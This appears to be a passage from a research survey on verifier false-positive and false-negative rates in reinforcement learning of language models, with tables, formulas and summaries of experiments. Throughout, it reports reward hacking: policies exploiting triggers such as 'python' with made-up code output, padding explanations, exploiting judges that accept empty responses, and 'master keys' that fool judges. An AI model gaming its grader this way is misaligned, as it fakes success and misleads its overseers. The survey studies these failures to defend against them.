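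The strategy earns an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.4 for an honest attempt, so training makes the strategy more common. In the next table, honest attempts still succeed 40% of the time.

| Chains using the strategy | Average reward | Sound chains | FPR | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 39.6% | 1.7% | 99% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 36% | 15.6% | 90% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 20% | 62.5% | 50% | 0.38 |
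| 90% | 0.94 | 4% | 93.8% | 10% | 0.06 |

The verifier would grade any given chain the same way in every row, but the policy now produces a different mix of chains. This is reward hacking because the reward more than doubles while the share of sound chains falls by 90%.

Rad and colleagues' rule assumes that every flawed chain is equally likely to be accepted, but here one kind is always accepted and the rest never are. So although J is positive in every row, the rule can't be used to conclude that the policy is learning to solve the problems.

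The strategy won't always spread. At the start, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a chain that uses it. If the policy used it in one chain out of 100,000, fewer than one group in 10,000 would contain such a chain, and the policy might never learn the strategy. Honest attempts can also improve in the meantime, because sound chains get the same positive advantage as the strategy, and once honest attempts always succeed, the strategy gets no extra reward.

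Hard problems push the policy towards the strategy most strongly. If one chain in a group uses the strategy and the other seven are honest attempts, the strategy gets an advantage of +2.65 when all seven fail and zero when they all succeed. Gupta and Joshi similarly describe a study where the policy could rewrite its own evaluator, and hacking took hold most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

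### Planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a perfect checker to see how each kind of error affects training. The task was to calculate sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could log the oracle reward (the reward a trusted checker would have given) alongside the training reward. Neither reward depended on the reasoning, except where a planted error did.

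Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions they answered correctly.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
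| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results of training with errors into three outcomes. One is a delay, in which the oracle reward lags behind that of error-free training but ends at a similar level. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays. With the format error, the policy first stopped using the rejected format and then learned arithmetic as usual. OLMo's result with random false negatives fits this category less well, since it was still 13.5 points behind when training ended.

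In a plateau, the oracle reward rises but levels off too low. The verifier that tolerated near misses had an FPR of nearly 1 by about step 50. From then on, almost every response earned a reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the policy had little to learn from. Some of the improvement before that point may reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic. Training raised the Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 69.2%, but the untrained model already scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its responses less randomly.

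In a collapse, the oracle reward falls. Rewarding "python" taught the models to write Python-like code and make up its output, because they could not run the code. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Rewarding "Certainly" mostly led the models to open with that word and then do the arithmetic properly.

#### Which triggers cause a collapse?

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how well each trigger goes together with right answers. They first calculate every response's advantage using the perfect checker. A trigger's conditional advantage is the average of these advantages over the responses that contain it. For a single question with many responses, this works out as:

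conditional advantage = (success rate with the trigger − overall success rate) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. If 40% of all responses are right, σ is 0.49. A trigger whose responses are right 60% of the time has a conditional advantage of +0.41, and one whose responses are right 20% of the time has −0.41.

They then used dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo training run for each. All of the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. These four show the pattern:

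| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, whether they were common or rare. The policy wrote them as part of a correct solution, and once they appeared throughout its outputs, the reward no longer differed between right and wrong answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were common. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy repeated its instructions and never gave an answer.

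In the last row, "let me verify" became less common and the model learned to solve the sums, even though the verifier accepted every response containing the phrase. The phrase should have spread according to the arithmetic of the worked example, but the model seems to have learned to solve the sums faster than it learned to use the trigger. A modest difference in starting frequency, 5.9% compared with 12.8%, may therefore determine whether a verifier's error is harmless or ruinous, although one run per phrase is thin evidence for where the boundary lies.

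#### Why the starting rates were a poor guide

The "python" verifier had a very low FPR at the start and no false negatives, so its J was close to 1. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5. The "python" verifier ruined both models even though its rates were much better.

Removing some false positives can make the trained policy worse. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that tolerated near misses, so that it accepted them only above the right answer or only below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and started with a lower FPR, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides roughly cancel, whereas a one-sided range trains the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

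False negatives can also mislead anyone relying on J. One verifier rejected every response in English, which gave it an FNR close to 1 and a J close to 0. A policy should learn nothing when J is zero, but both Qwen and OLMo improved after a delay. Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo stayed in English and confused the language detector by inserting repetitive words.

The same verifier can also affect different policies differently. When training started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the "python" verifier did no harm, because the model never wrote that word during training. The verifier that tolerated near misses had only caused a plateau before, but with this model it caused a collapse at every tolerance tested except 0.01%.

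Making the trigger less reliable helped considerably. When the word "python" got a response accepted only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and training was close to normal. At 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen run began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. The worked example suggests why. A response with invented output earns about 0.5 or 0.8 on average in these two cases, and honest attempts, which start at about 0.2, can eventually earn more, which is impossible when the trigger always works.

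OLMo3-32B, a larger model, showed the same three outcomes. All these results come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed, so they show what systematic errors can do, but not how often real verifiers make them.

### Padding an explanation

Arunkumar and colleagues studied a more natural kind of error, in which the verifier checks a reasonable property that isn't quite the one its designers want. In their task of explaining access-control decisions, a program identified exactly which features mattered, so they could calculate a true score for every explanation. The score rewards naming those features and penalizes naming others.

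One verifier tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Extra features never make an explanation insufficient, so a policy can satisfy this verifier by naming nearly everything. Late in training, one explanation named eight features, of which only three mattered. It was bound to pass the sufficiency test, but the five irrelevant features would lower its true score to about 0.55 before any other penalties.

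After 150 training steps, this verifier gave the policy an average score of 0.940 on held-out cases, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In two runs, the number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6 even though the explanations became shorter, so a limit on length would not have caught the padding. A different verifier, which checked only that the explanation included the relevant features, had the same weakness, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

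By contrast, a verifier that checked only the decision, allow or block, gave the policy no signal to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Nearly every response already had the right decision, so every response in a group usually earned the same reward. The policy's true score ended at 0.714, about where it began. The verifier accepted practically any explanation, however bad, but the policy could not gain reward by making its explanations worse.

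Arunkumar and colleagues report no FPR because these rewards are graded scores rather than verdicts. They measured selection error instead, the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher. It was 21% for the sufficiency verifier and 31% for a verifier with heavy random noise. Training with either one left the true score between about 0.64 and 0.67, but the noisy verifier gave poor scores throughout, ending at 0.456, while the sufficiency verifier gave nearly perfect ones. Someone watching only the training reward would have suspected a problem with the noisy run and thought the sufficiency run was going well.

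Training with a language-model judge did no measurable harm. The judge's scores were too high at first, averaging 0.884 against a true score of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it. But the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, and the policy ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for training on the exact score. Inflated scores alone give a policy nothing to exploit if better explanations still score higher.

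The task is narrow, and none of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters. The size of the damage also varied for reasons the researchers couldn't find. Compared with exact training, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original software and by 0.017 to 0.096 points in all ten runs on a second implementation.

### Hacking of trained verifiers

A policy can find errors in a grader even when no one planted them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and a small language model that rechecked the answers the rules rejected. They used two versions of the small model, one as released and one fine-tuned for verification. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the small model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its TPR from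 0.49 to 0.62.

GPT-4o served as an oracle, grading the final answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply, the oracle reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. Like some other judges, this verifier accepted responses without any content, and the policy had learned to exploit that. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when training used the original verifier, which was less accurate, and 55.0% when it used rules alone.

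The original verifier also accepted many deliberately worthless responses in separate tests, but the policy never learned to produce them during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier. They also trained against xVerify-3B-Ia, a model that gives a verdict without writing reasoning. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, which is encouraging but comes from one experiment.

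Chance also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a policy against a judge with ten random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed. Someone who ran only one seed could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

#### Rubric judges

Open-ended questions often have no single right answer to check, so developers give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and reward the policy for each criterion the judge considers met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the verdicts, but its judgments never affected training.

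Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge since the last check that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on medical questions with the weak judge, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

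These figures are shares of newly credited criteria, not FPRs. Mahmoud and colleagues measured "false-positive rates" before training, such as 10.3% for the weak judge on medical criteria, but these are shares of all verdicts. If the panel considered half of those criteria unmet, the weak judge's FPR would be about 21%.

The weak judge wrongly credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, merely implied the required point, or discussed the right topic without making the specific claim. The mix of these errors hardly changed during training, so the policy apparently found more opportunities to exploit the same errors rather than discovering new ones. The damage also showed up on an external medical benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still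 improving at the end.

Using a better judge does not fix a flawed rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4% of prompts, judges comparing responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. If a rubric gives no credit for concision, a judge can apply it perfectly and still reward a worse response, and error rates measured against the rubric would not show the problem.

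#### Process reward models and rules

Scoring every step does not prevent hacking. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used a process reward model's scores as the reward for whole chains. The reward kept rising while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by using the process reward model only when every chain in a group had failed the ordinary check.

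Style can be one trigger of reward hacking. Tiwari and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's responses, which removed 43% of the gain in reward. This suggests that much of the gain came from wording rather than logic. One process reward model had resisted attacks that search directly for high-scoring text, but a policy still learned to hack it in training.

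Simple rules can have exploitable gaps too. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained policies on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule to explain some labeled examples. Their checker tested only whether the answer gave the right labels. Policies learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and training reward began to diverge from true reward at about step 250. The checker worked as written, so an audit for bugs in its code would not have caught the problem.

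### Leaky tests that did little harm

If every accepted flawed chain encouraged hacking, weak test suites should severely harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang tested this on 250 MBPP programming tasks. Zhang trained one set of policies on the original tests, about three per task, and another on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both sets started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained for 400 steps with five random seeds.

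The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the larger suites. On held-out tasks graded by the larger suites, policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the larger suites, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives changed little during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

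Part of the explanation is that Zhang could confirm real errors in only about half of these false positives (1,342 of 2,821).

Many rewarded programs were still buggy, and training gave the model an incentive to write them. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only false positives received positive advantage. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

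These bugs seem to have lacked a common trigger. In the largest cluster of real errors, all 55 programs were different. A program that passes three weak tests on one task earns no reward on the next, whereas writing "python" worked on every question in Egashira's experiment. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that the tests let through old errors rather than causing new ones. Where right and wrong programs passed in the same group, they got equal advantages, so training didn't favor the wrong ones.

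The result covers only small models and short training. A more capable policy might notice that the tests cover few inputs and write programs that handle only those, a strategy that would carry over between tasks. Zhang continued training to 800 steps and found no growth in false positives, but trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the policies trained on the original tests were 1.60 points behind, a hint of harm. Zhang treats this finding as exploratory, and it did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

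### When is a high FPR harmless and a low one dangerous?

A high FPR can be harmless if honest attempts still earn more reward than any other strategy. Suppose a verifier accepts every sound chain and a random half of flawed ones. If 40% of honest attempts are sound, an honest attempt earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 on average, while a deliberately flawed chain earns 0.50, so the policy keeps trying to solve the problem. In the worked example, the FPR was only 1.7%, but an honest attempt earned 0.4 and the wrong strategy earned 1.0.

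Even an FPR close to 100% can be tolerable if the policy has another source of reward. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifiers with the perfect checker in one training step out of ten. The policies still learned the triggers, and the flawed verifiers' FPR usually still rose to nearly 1. But a verifier that accepts everything gives no signal, so the policies learned from the perfect checker's steps, and in most cases where training had plateaued, it was now only delayed. The "python" trigger required the perfect checker more often because the policies wrote fake code instead of doing the arithmetic. Using the checker in one step out of ten did not prevent the collapse, but using it in one step out of two did.

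A verifier with a low FPR is still dangerous when the few flawed chains it accepts share a trigger that the policy already produces occasionally, that works on many problems, and that gets chains accepted more often than real attempts to solve the problem succeed. The danger is greatest when producing the trigger interferes with solving the problem. Two verifiers could each accept 10 of the same 604 flawed chains and so have the same FPR of 1.7%. The policy can learn to exploit a verifier whose ten mistakes all come from the same trigger, but it has little to learn from ten unrelated mistakes on different problems.

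## How should false positives be traded against false negatives?

A stricter verifier accepts fewer flawed chains but also fewer sound ones, so lowering one error rate usually raises the other. The best balance depends on how common sound chains are, how much harm each error does, and whether the developer uses the verdicts to select answers or to train a policy.

### The ROC curve

If a verifier returns a score, each threshold gives one TPR and one FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. It starts at (0, 0), where the verifier rejects everything, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. Random scores give the diagonal, and J is the height of the curve above it. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial, plots TPR against TNR instead, which produces a mirror image of the ROC curve.

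*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) measured four points on the curve of the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, using 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The published rates imply that about 51% of the responses were correct.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% | 0.51 |
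| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% | 0.44 |

J peaks at a threshold of 3, while precision is still rising at 7. At 7, the FNR is close to El Mansouri and colleagues' figure for this model, but the FPR is nine times as high as theirs. The problems here are harder, and the wrong answers are actual model outputs.

Changing the verifier can help more than changing the threshold. The rule-based checker math-verify, as configured in the training library verl, accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the incorrect ones. Its true positive rate was higher and its false positive rate lower than the reward model's at its strictest setting.

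Researchers often summarize an ROC curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a random sound chain scores higher than a random flawed one. The area includes thresholds nobody would use, so two verifiers with the same AUC can have very different true positive rates at low false positive rates.

### Putting a price on each error

Let p be the base rate, C_FN the cost of rejecting a sound chain and C_FP the cost of accepting a flawed one. The expected cost per chain is:

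cost = p × FNR × C_FN + (1 − p) × FPR × C_FP

Lowering the threshold raises TPR, which saves money, and raises FPR, which costs money. It pays off as long as:

(rise in TPR) / (rise in FPR) > (1 − p) × C_FP / (p × C_FN)

For AceMath, going from 7 to 5 gains 11.4 points of TPR for 5.8 points of FPR, a ratio of 2.0. The next two steps have ratios of 1.1 and 0.6. The best choice in four cases is therefore:

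| Sound chains | Cost of a false positive | Ratio needed | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false negative | 1 | Threshold 3 |
| 50% | Three times as much | 3 | Threshold 7 |
| 80% | Same | 0.25 | Threshold 1 |
| 20% | Same | 4 | Reject everything |

In the last case, even going from rejecting everything to a threshold of 7 has a ratio of only 3.4. Rejecting everything would end training, so giving each error a fixed weight isn't enough to settle the tradeoff when the verdicts are used as rewards.

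Choosing the threshold with the highest J is the same as requiring a ratio of 1. At a base rate of 20%, this assumes that a false positive is a quarter as bad as a false negative.

### Checking twice

A developer can also change the rates by checking each chain more than once. Suppose 20% of chains are sound and a verifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. If its errors on separate checks are independent, the options are:

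| Rule for accepting | TPR | FPR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Both of two checks accept | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 95% |
| Either of two checks accepts | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 57% |
| At least two of three accept | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 90% |

Requiring both votes to accept squares each rate, which lowers a rate near 1 only slightly but nearly eliminates one near 0. J becomes TPR² − FPR², which is the original J multiplied by TPR + FPR. It stays at 0.80 here only because TPR and FPR add up to 1. For a lenient verifier, the sum is above 1, so requiring both votes raises J. Accepting on either vote multiplies the original J by 2 − TPR − FPR, which raises it when the sum is below 1, as it is for a verifier that is too strict.

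#### Judges make the same mistakes

Real checks are rarely independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective votes for k judges:

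effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

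These items are not reasoning chains. Kohli also deliberately included many that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But a test in which the judges had to pick the better of two responses gave a similar result, 2.0 effective votes.

Requiring two checks to agree helps much less when their verdicts are correlated. If the verdicts on chains of the same kind have correlation ρ, both checks accept a sound chain with probability TPR² + ρ × TPR × (1 − TPR). For flawed chains, FPR replaces TPR in the formula. With ρ = 0.39, a value borrowed from Kohli, the double check has a TPR of 0.85, an FPR of 0.045, and a precision of 82%, well short of 95%.

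Cleverer ways of combining judges' votes may not help much. In Kohli's tests, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a more successful method, CARE, which models what the judges have in common. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and stopped two "master keys", short strings that trick judges into accepting worthless responses. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either approach in reinforcement learning.

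### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers also use verifiers outside training, by sampling many answers and keeping one that the verifier rates highly. In rejection sampling, the model writes answers until the verifier accepts one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that, when answers are labeled right or wrong, the accuracy of the accepted answer equals the verifier's precision. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of answers the verifier accepts.

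In the example with a 20% base rate, a single check accepts an answer after 3.8 attempts on average, and that answer is right 69% of the time. Requiring two independent acceptances raises the average to 5.9 attempts and the accuracy to 95%. A false negative only leads to another attempt, so a stricter check adds relatively little work here.

Sampling more attempts doesn't correct a verifier's false positives. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, only 8% of the answers that the same single check accepts are right. A larger budget makes the verifier more likely to accept something eventually, but doesn't change that 8%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) argues that when the verifier is a set of unit tests or a language-model judge, extra computing power alone can't distinguish false positives from true ones.

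A developer can, however, spend the extra attempts on a stricter threshold. Dorner and colleagues work out how far this can go. If TPR falls to zero along with FPR, the accuracy at an unlimited budget approaches:

limit = s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at (0, 0), which is the ratio of TPR to FPR at the strictest thresholds. With a base rate of 20%, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 69% and a slope of 100 gives 96%. If the verifier still accepts some right answers at an FPR of exactly zero, accuracy reaches 100% at a finite cost.

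This part of the curve has little effect on results at small budgets, which depend on lenient thresholds near (1, 1). Dorner and colleagues prove that the same accuracy at a small budget can usually be followed by either no further improvement or eventual perfect accuracy. On one grade-school problem, two verifiers performed alike at small budgets, then diverged as the budget grew.

The same limit applies to best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Under mild assumptions, rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average compute, but both methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows. Best-of-N is easier to run in parallel and uses a predictable amount of compute.

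### Rewarding hard problems

In training, a strict grader not only makes more attempts necessary but also leaves more groups on hard problems without an accepted chain to learn from. Tao and colleagues tested a very strict string checker with an FPR of 0.3% but a TPR of only 10.1%. If 5% of a policy's chains are sound, that checker would accept at least one sound chain in 4% of groups of eight. Math-verify, with a TPR of 68.4%, would accept at least one in 24% of groups.

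Their training runs suggest that this can matter more than precision. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained it with either math-verify or AceMath as the reward. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks with easily checked answers. The fine-tuned model started at 48.2.

| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Math-verify | 58.3 | 47.4 |
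| AceMath | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| HERO (both combined) | 62.0 | 56.8 |

The precise rule was the better reward where it could recognize most right answers. Where it couldn't, training on the rule made the policy slightly worse, while training on the less precise reward model still improved it a good deal. However, on two benchmarks with hard-to-check answers, the rule-trained policy from the last column scored slightly higher than the AceMath-trained one (54.2 versus 53.7).

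#### Cascades

A cascade gives only some chains a second check. In the usual design, a model rechecks what a rule has rejected. If the model accepts a share t of the sound chains it sees and a share f of the flawed ones, the combined rates are:

TPR = TPR of the rule + (1 − TPR of the rule) × t

FPR = FPR of the rule + (1 − FPR of the rule) × f

This cascade can raise TPR and FPR but can't lower either. With math-verify's rates on Tao's problems, a model that accepts 90% of the wrongly rejected answers would raise J as long as it accepted fewer than 28% of the wrong ones. But precision could still fall sharply on hard problems, as in the earlier example with a second verifier.

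The gains in training have been modest. TinyV's results were mixed, and Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' cascade gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Replacing the rule entirely with xVerify, a much more accurate classifier, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

The opposite cascade rechecks the chains that the first verifier accepted, which lowers FPR but can also lower TPR. It suits an answer checker whose main error is accepting right answers with bad reasoning. In Mang and colleagues' human-labeled sample, keeping only the right-answer chains that Gemini also accepted would have raised the share with sound reasoning from 65% to 98%.

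#### HERO

HERO, Tao and colleagues' hybrid reward, uses the rule to split each group of chains into accepted and rejected, and the reward model to rank the chains within each set. It rescales the reward model's scores to between −α and α for rejected chains and between 1 − β and 1 + β for accepted ones. With both constants at 0.05, every accepted chain gets at least 0.95 and every rejected one at most 0.05, so a high score from the reward model can't lift a rejected chain above an accepted one. Adding the two scores together instead made training unstable.

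The main benefit comes from ranking the chains the rule rejected. On a benchmark of hard-to-check answers, ranking only the accepted chains raised the score from 62.2 to 65.2, while ranking only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4 and ranking both raised it to 73.2. HERO doesn't change the rule's FNR, but it reduces the harm from false negatives because a wrongly rejected sound chain can get a higher reward than flawed chains that were also rejected.

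The risk is greatest in groups where the rule rejects every chain, because the reward model alone then determines which chains are encouraged. The narrow range of rewards offers less protection than it seems to, since GRPO's normalization enlarges small differences. If eight rejected chains have evenly spaced rewards from −0.05 to 0.05, the best gets an advantage of about +1.5, even if all eight are flawed. In these groups, a policy could learn to get high scores from the reward model without reasoning correctly. The rule still limits the damage, because in any group with an accepted chain, the rejected chains get lower rewards than the accepted one.

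### Precision or J?

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved disagreement about which measure to aim for. They cite Plesner and colleagues as advising that precision come first, and Rad and colleagues as advising that J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) be maximized. Neither target works alone. On a typical ROC curve, precision is highest at the strictest thresholds, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and J doesn't account for how rare sound chains are.

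Plesner's evidence for favoring precision comes from two judges that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. Both accepted more than 90% of the good programs, but the smaller judge had lower precision. The policy trained with it peaked at a score of 0.704 and then declined, while the peak was 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.900 with real tests. There was only one run per judge, and each judge graded its own policy's programs. A worsening policy lowers its judge's precision, so the smaller judge's low precision may have been partly a result of the bad training. Plesner and colleagues write that their experiments don't establish a general preference between precision and recall.

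Rad's own theory doesn't quite support maximizing J, either, because the learning signal under random errors is J/σ, not J alone. For AceMath's four thresholds, assuming the same error rates at every difficulty, J/σ is:

| Sound chains | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.98 | **1.03** | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | **1.20** | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

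J is highest at a threshold of 3 in every row, but the strongest signal comes from a stricter threshold on hard problems and a looser one on easy problems. The differences between neighboring thresholds are small, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

The balance between false positives and false negatives matters more when errors aren't random. Dorner and colleagues show that the ideal policy for a reward approaches the one rejection sampling would produce as the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero. If the verifier always gives the same chain the same verdict, the ideal policy produces the starting model's accepted chains in their original proportions. The share of sound chains then equals the verifier's precision, which is 69% in the example with a 20% base rate, however long training lasts. If the verifier's errors are drawn afresh each time,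 a sound chain receives an average reward of 0.90 and a flawed one 0.10, so the ideal policy produces only sound chains, as it would for any positive J.

Rules and reward models usually give the same chain the same grade each time, which is a reason to favor precision. That reason is stronger if the policy can learn to trigger false positives. But real policies also generalize between chains, so their final mix of sound and flawed reasoning may not exactly match the starting model's.

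Low precision does less harm if the verifier's verdicts only adjust a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded a policy for agreeing with its own most common answer, and used a verifier with a precision of 25% to 39% to help weight the votes. The weighted votes beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers made the results worse.

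## How should the rates be measured when they change during training?

Developers should measure a verifier's true and false positive rates on the policy's own chains and repeat the measurement during training. Both rates depend on how hard the problems are and what kinds of mistakes the policy makes, so rates measured before training or on another model's chains can be very inaccurate.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

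Zhou and colleagues tested how much a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the chains. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each wrote solutions and graded the solutions of all 15. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 in logic, reading and science. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the judges graded eight of these, half right and half wrong where possible, without seeing a reference answer.

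The judges accepted more right answers on easier problems, probably because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On a hard problem, it may then reject a right answer that differs from its own wrong one. In the hard group, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections involved this kind of mistake. The earlier FNRs of 49.0% and 0.6%, for the hardest and easiest quarters of problems, also come from this study.

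TNR showed no consistent relationship with difficulty, but it fell sharply when a stronger model had written the solutions. As a judge of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Its J on the stronger model's solutions could be at most 0.17. Harder problems don't explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that all of them had sometimes got wrong.

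Weaker models often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic slips or never gave an answer. Stronger models were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, which left the judge less to notice. GPT-4.1-mini looked for surface errors in 98,782 wrong solutions and found fewer in those by stronger models.

Zhou and colleagues labeled solutions by their final answers, so their FPRs leave out flawed chains that reach the right answer. Errors in the answer keys may also exaggerate the fall in TNR, because some of a strong model's right answers are labeled as mistakes.

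The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, but two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict showed the same fall in TNR. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the written justifications of newer models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Its three language-model raters had more trouble judging more accurate models, mainly because of those models' wrong answers.

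Verifiers written as programs can have the opposite problem. In *VerifierBench*, 19 recent models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions but rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the attacks and only 23% of the valid solutions. These results show how current models err when they write verifiers, but not how the rates change as an agent improves.

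None of these studies followed a single policy through training. Gupta and Joshi consider it only a hypothesis that checkers with a reference answer make more errors as a policy improves. The evidence is stronger for some other rewards. Egashira's planted errors pushed the FPR close to 1 within 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi also describe a run that rewarded agreement with the policy's own most common answer. The share of correct rewards in that run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

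### Why synthetic mistakes are a poor substitute

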